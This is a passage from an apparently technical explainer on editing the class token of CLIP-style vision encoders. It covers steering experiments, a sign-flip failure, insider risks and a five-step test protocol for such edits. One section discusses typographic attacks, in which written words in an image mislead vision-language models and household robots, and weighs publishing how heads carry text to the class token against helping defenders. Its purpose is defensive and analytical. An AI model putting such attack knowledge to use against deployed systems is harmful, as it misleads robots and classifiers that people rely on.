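Every class score in an ordinary classifier comes from the final class token, so anyone who can replace that vector can choose the label. Chatzoudis and colleagues showed how much control this gives when they tested the limits of VS2. For each class, they averaged the sparse features of the ten images that CLIP classified most confidently, then used the average for an image's true class to steer its class token. Accuracy rose from CLIP's usual 61.07% to 97.5% on CIFAR-100, and reached 91.04% on CUB-200. They steered only towards the right class, where the image's own evidence helps, so steering towards a wrong class might succeed less often.

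Accidental changes to the class token can be just as powerful. In another test, Chatzoudis and colleagues reversed the signs of the token's sparse features, rebuilt the token from them, and used it in place of the original. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.06%, far below the 1% expected from guessing. A sign error in the correction code could similarly ruin a system's accuracy even if all 86 million of its weights were intact.

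Publishing how information reaches the class token may also help attackers. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could be used to make typographic attacks more effective, and they didn't test attacks that adapt to their defence. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies typographic attacks on household robots, cites the finding that specialised heads carry written words to the class token. It uses the finding to explain why the weakness persists across models of different sizes, but doesn't show that this knowledge made any attack stronger. Gabriel Goh and colleagues had described the attack in 2021, before this explanation existed, and it needed only a handwritten label. *Not What You Asked For* reports that accuracy fell by an average of 26% under such attacks in a later benchmark of 99 vision-language models. The same knowledge made Dyslexify possible, so keeping it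 secret would have hindered defenders too.

A class-token edit adds less to the real danger from insiders than it may seem, because anyone able to change the running network can probably change the classifier's weights as well. The edit creates a new opening mainly if the team stores the vector somewhere less secure than the weights, such as a settings file that many people can change. A vector of 768 numbers takes up only about 3 kilobytes at ordinary precision, so the team can easily record every version, require a second person's approval and have the system check at startup that the vector matches the approved one.

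### A test protocol

Five tests address these risks. The engineer should decide what counts as a failure before running them, because almost any edit looks successful on some measure.

1. Compare the edit with random directions. A purely random direction is too easy to beat, since ablating one in 768 dimensions removes on average only 1/768 of the token's squared length. A stricter control shuffles the "water" and "land" labels within each class of bird, computes a direction from the shuffled groups and applies the same edit. These directions tend to follow the ways in which class tokens really vary. If the real direction beats 99 of these controls, luck is an unlikely explanation. The control matters because random choices can help too, as some of the random heads that Gandelsman and colleagues tried did. Liu and colleagues checked that a direction unrelated to text gave a diffuse attribution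 map, but that tests the score they use to find heads, not the gain in accuracy.

2. Report results for every class and group, with corrected and newly broken predictions counted separately. Small groups need caution. If an edit breaks none of 100 correct woodpecker predictions, the true rate of breakage could still be almost 3%. The team should also state how it calculates the rate. Ricci and colleagues divide newly broken predictions by all test images, while Sheng and Lu divide by those the old model got right. In the bird example, the results are 2.5% and 2.8%, but the gap widens as the original accuracy falls.

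3. Test the edit under conditions that played no part in designing it. Waterbirds makes this easy, because the engineer can estimate the direction from bamboo and ocean, then test it on broadleaf forest and lake. Photographs from another camera or season would be a harder test. The losses that VS2 caused on unfamiliar datasets show why this test matters.

4. Run every system that uses the encoder, with the edit on and off. After a final-layer edit, systems that read only patch tokens should give exactly the same output both times. If they don't, the edit is reaching something the engineer didn't expect. If they show the original bias, they need a correction of their own.

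5. Build an off switch and try it before release. With the edit off, the predictions on a stored set of images should match the original model's exactly. A switch that acts on each image separately can also limit damage, but it may weaken the correction. In the later method from Liu and colleagues, one such switch reduced the average loss on ordinary images from 1.0 point to 0.2. Accuracy on the attacked photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues fell from 82.4% to 76.8%, because the switch sometimes left a text head running when the image contained a misleading word.
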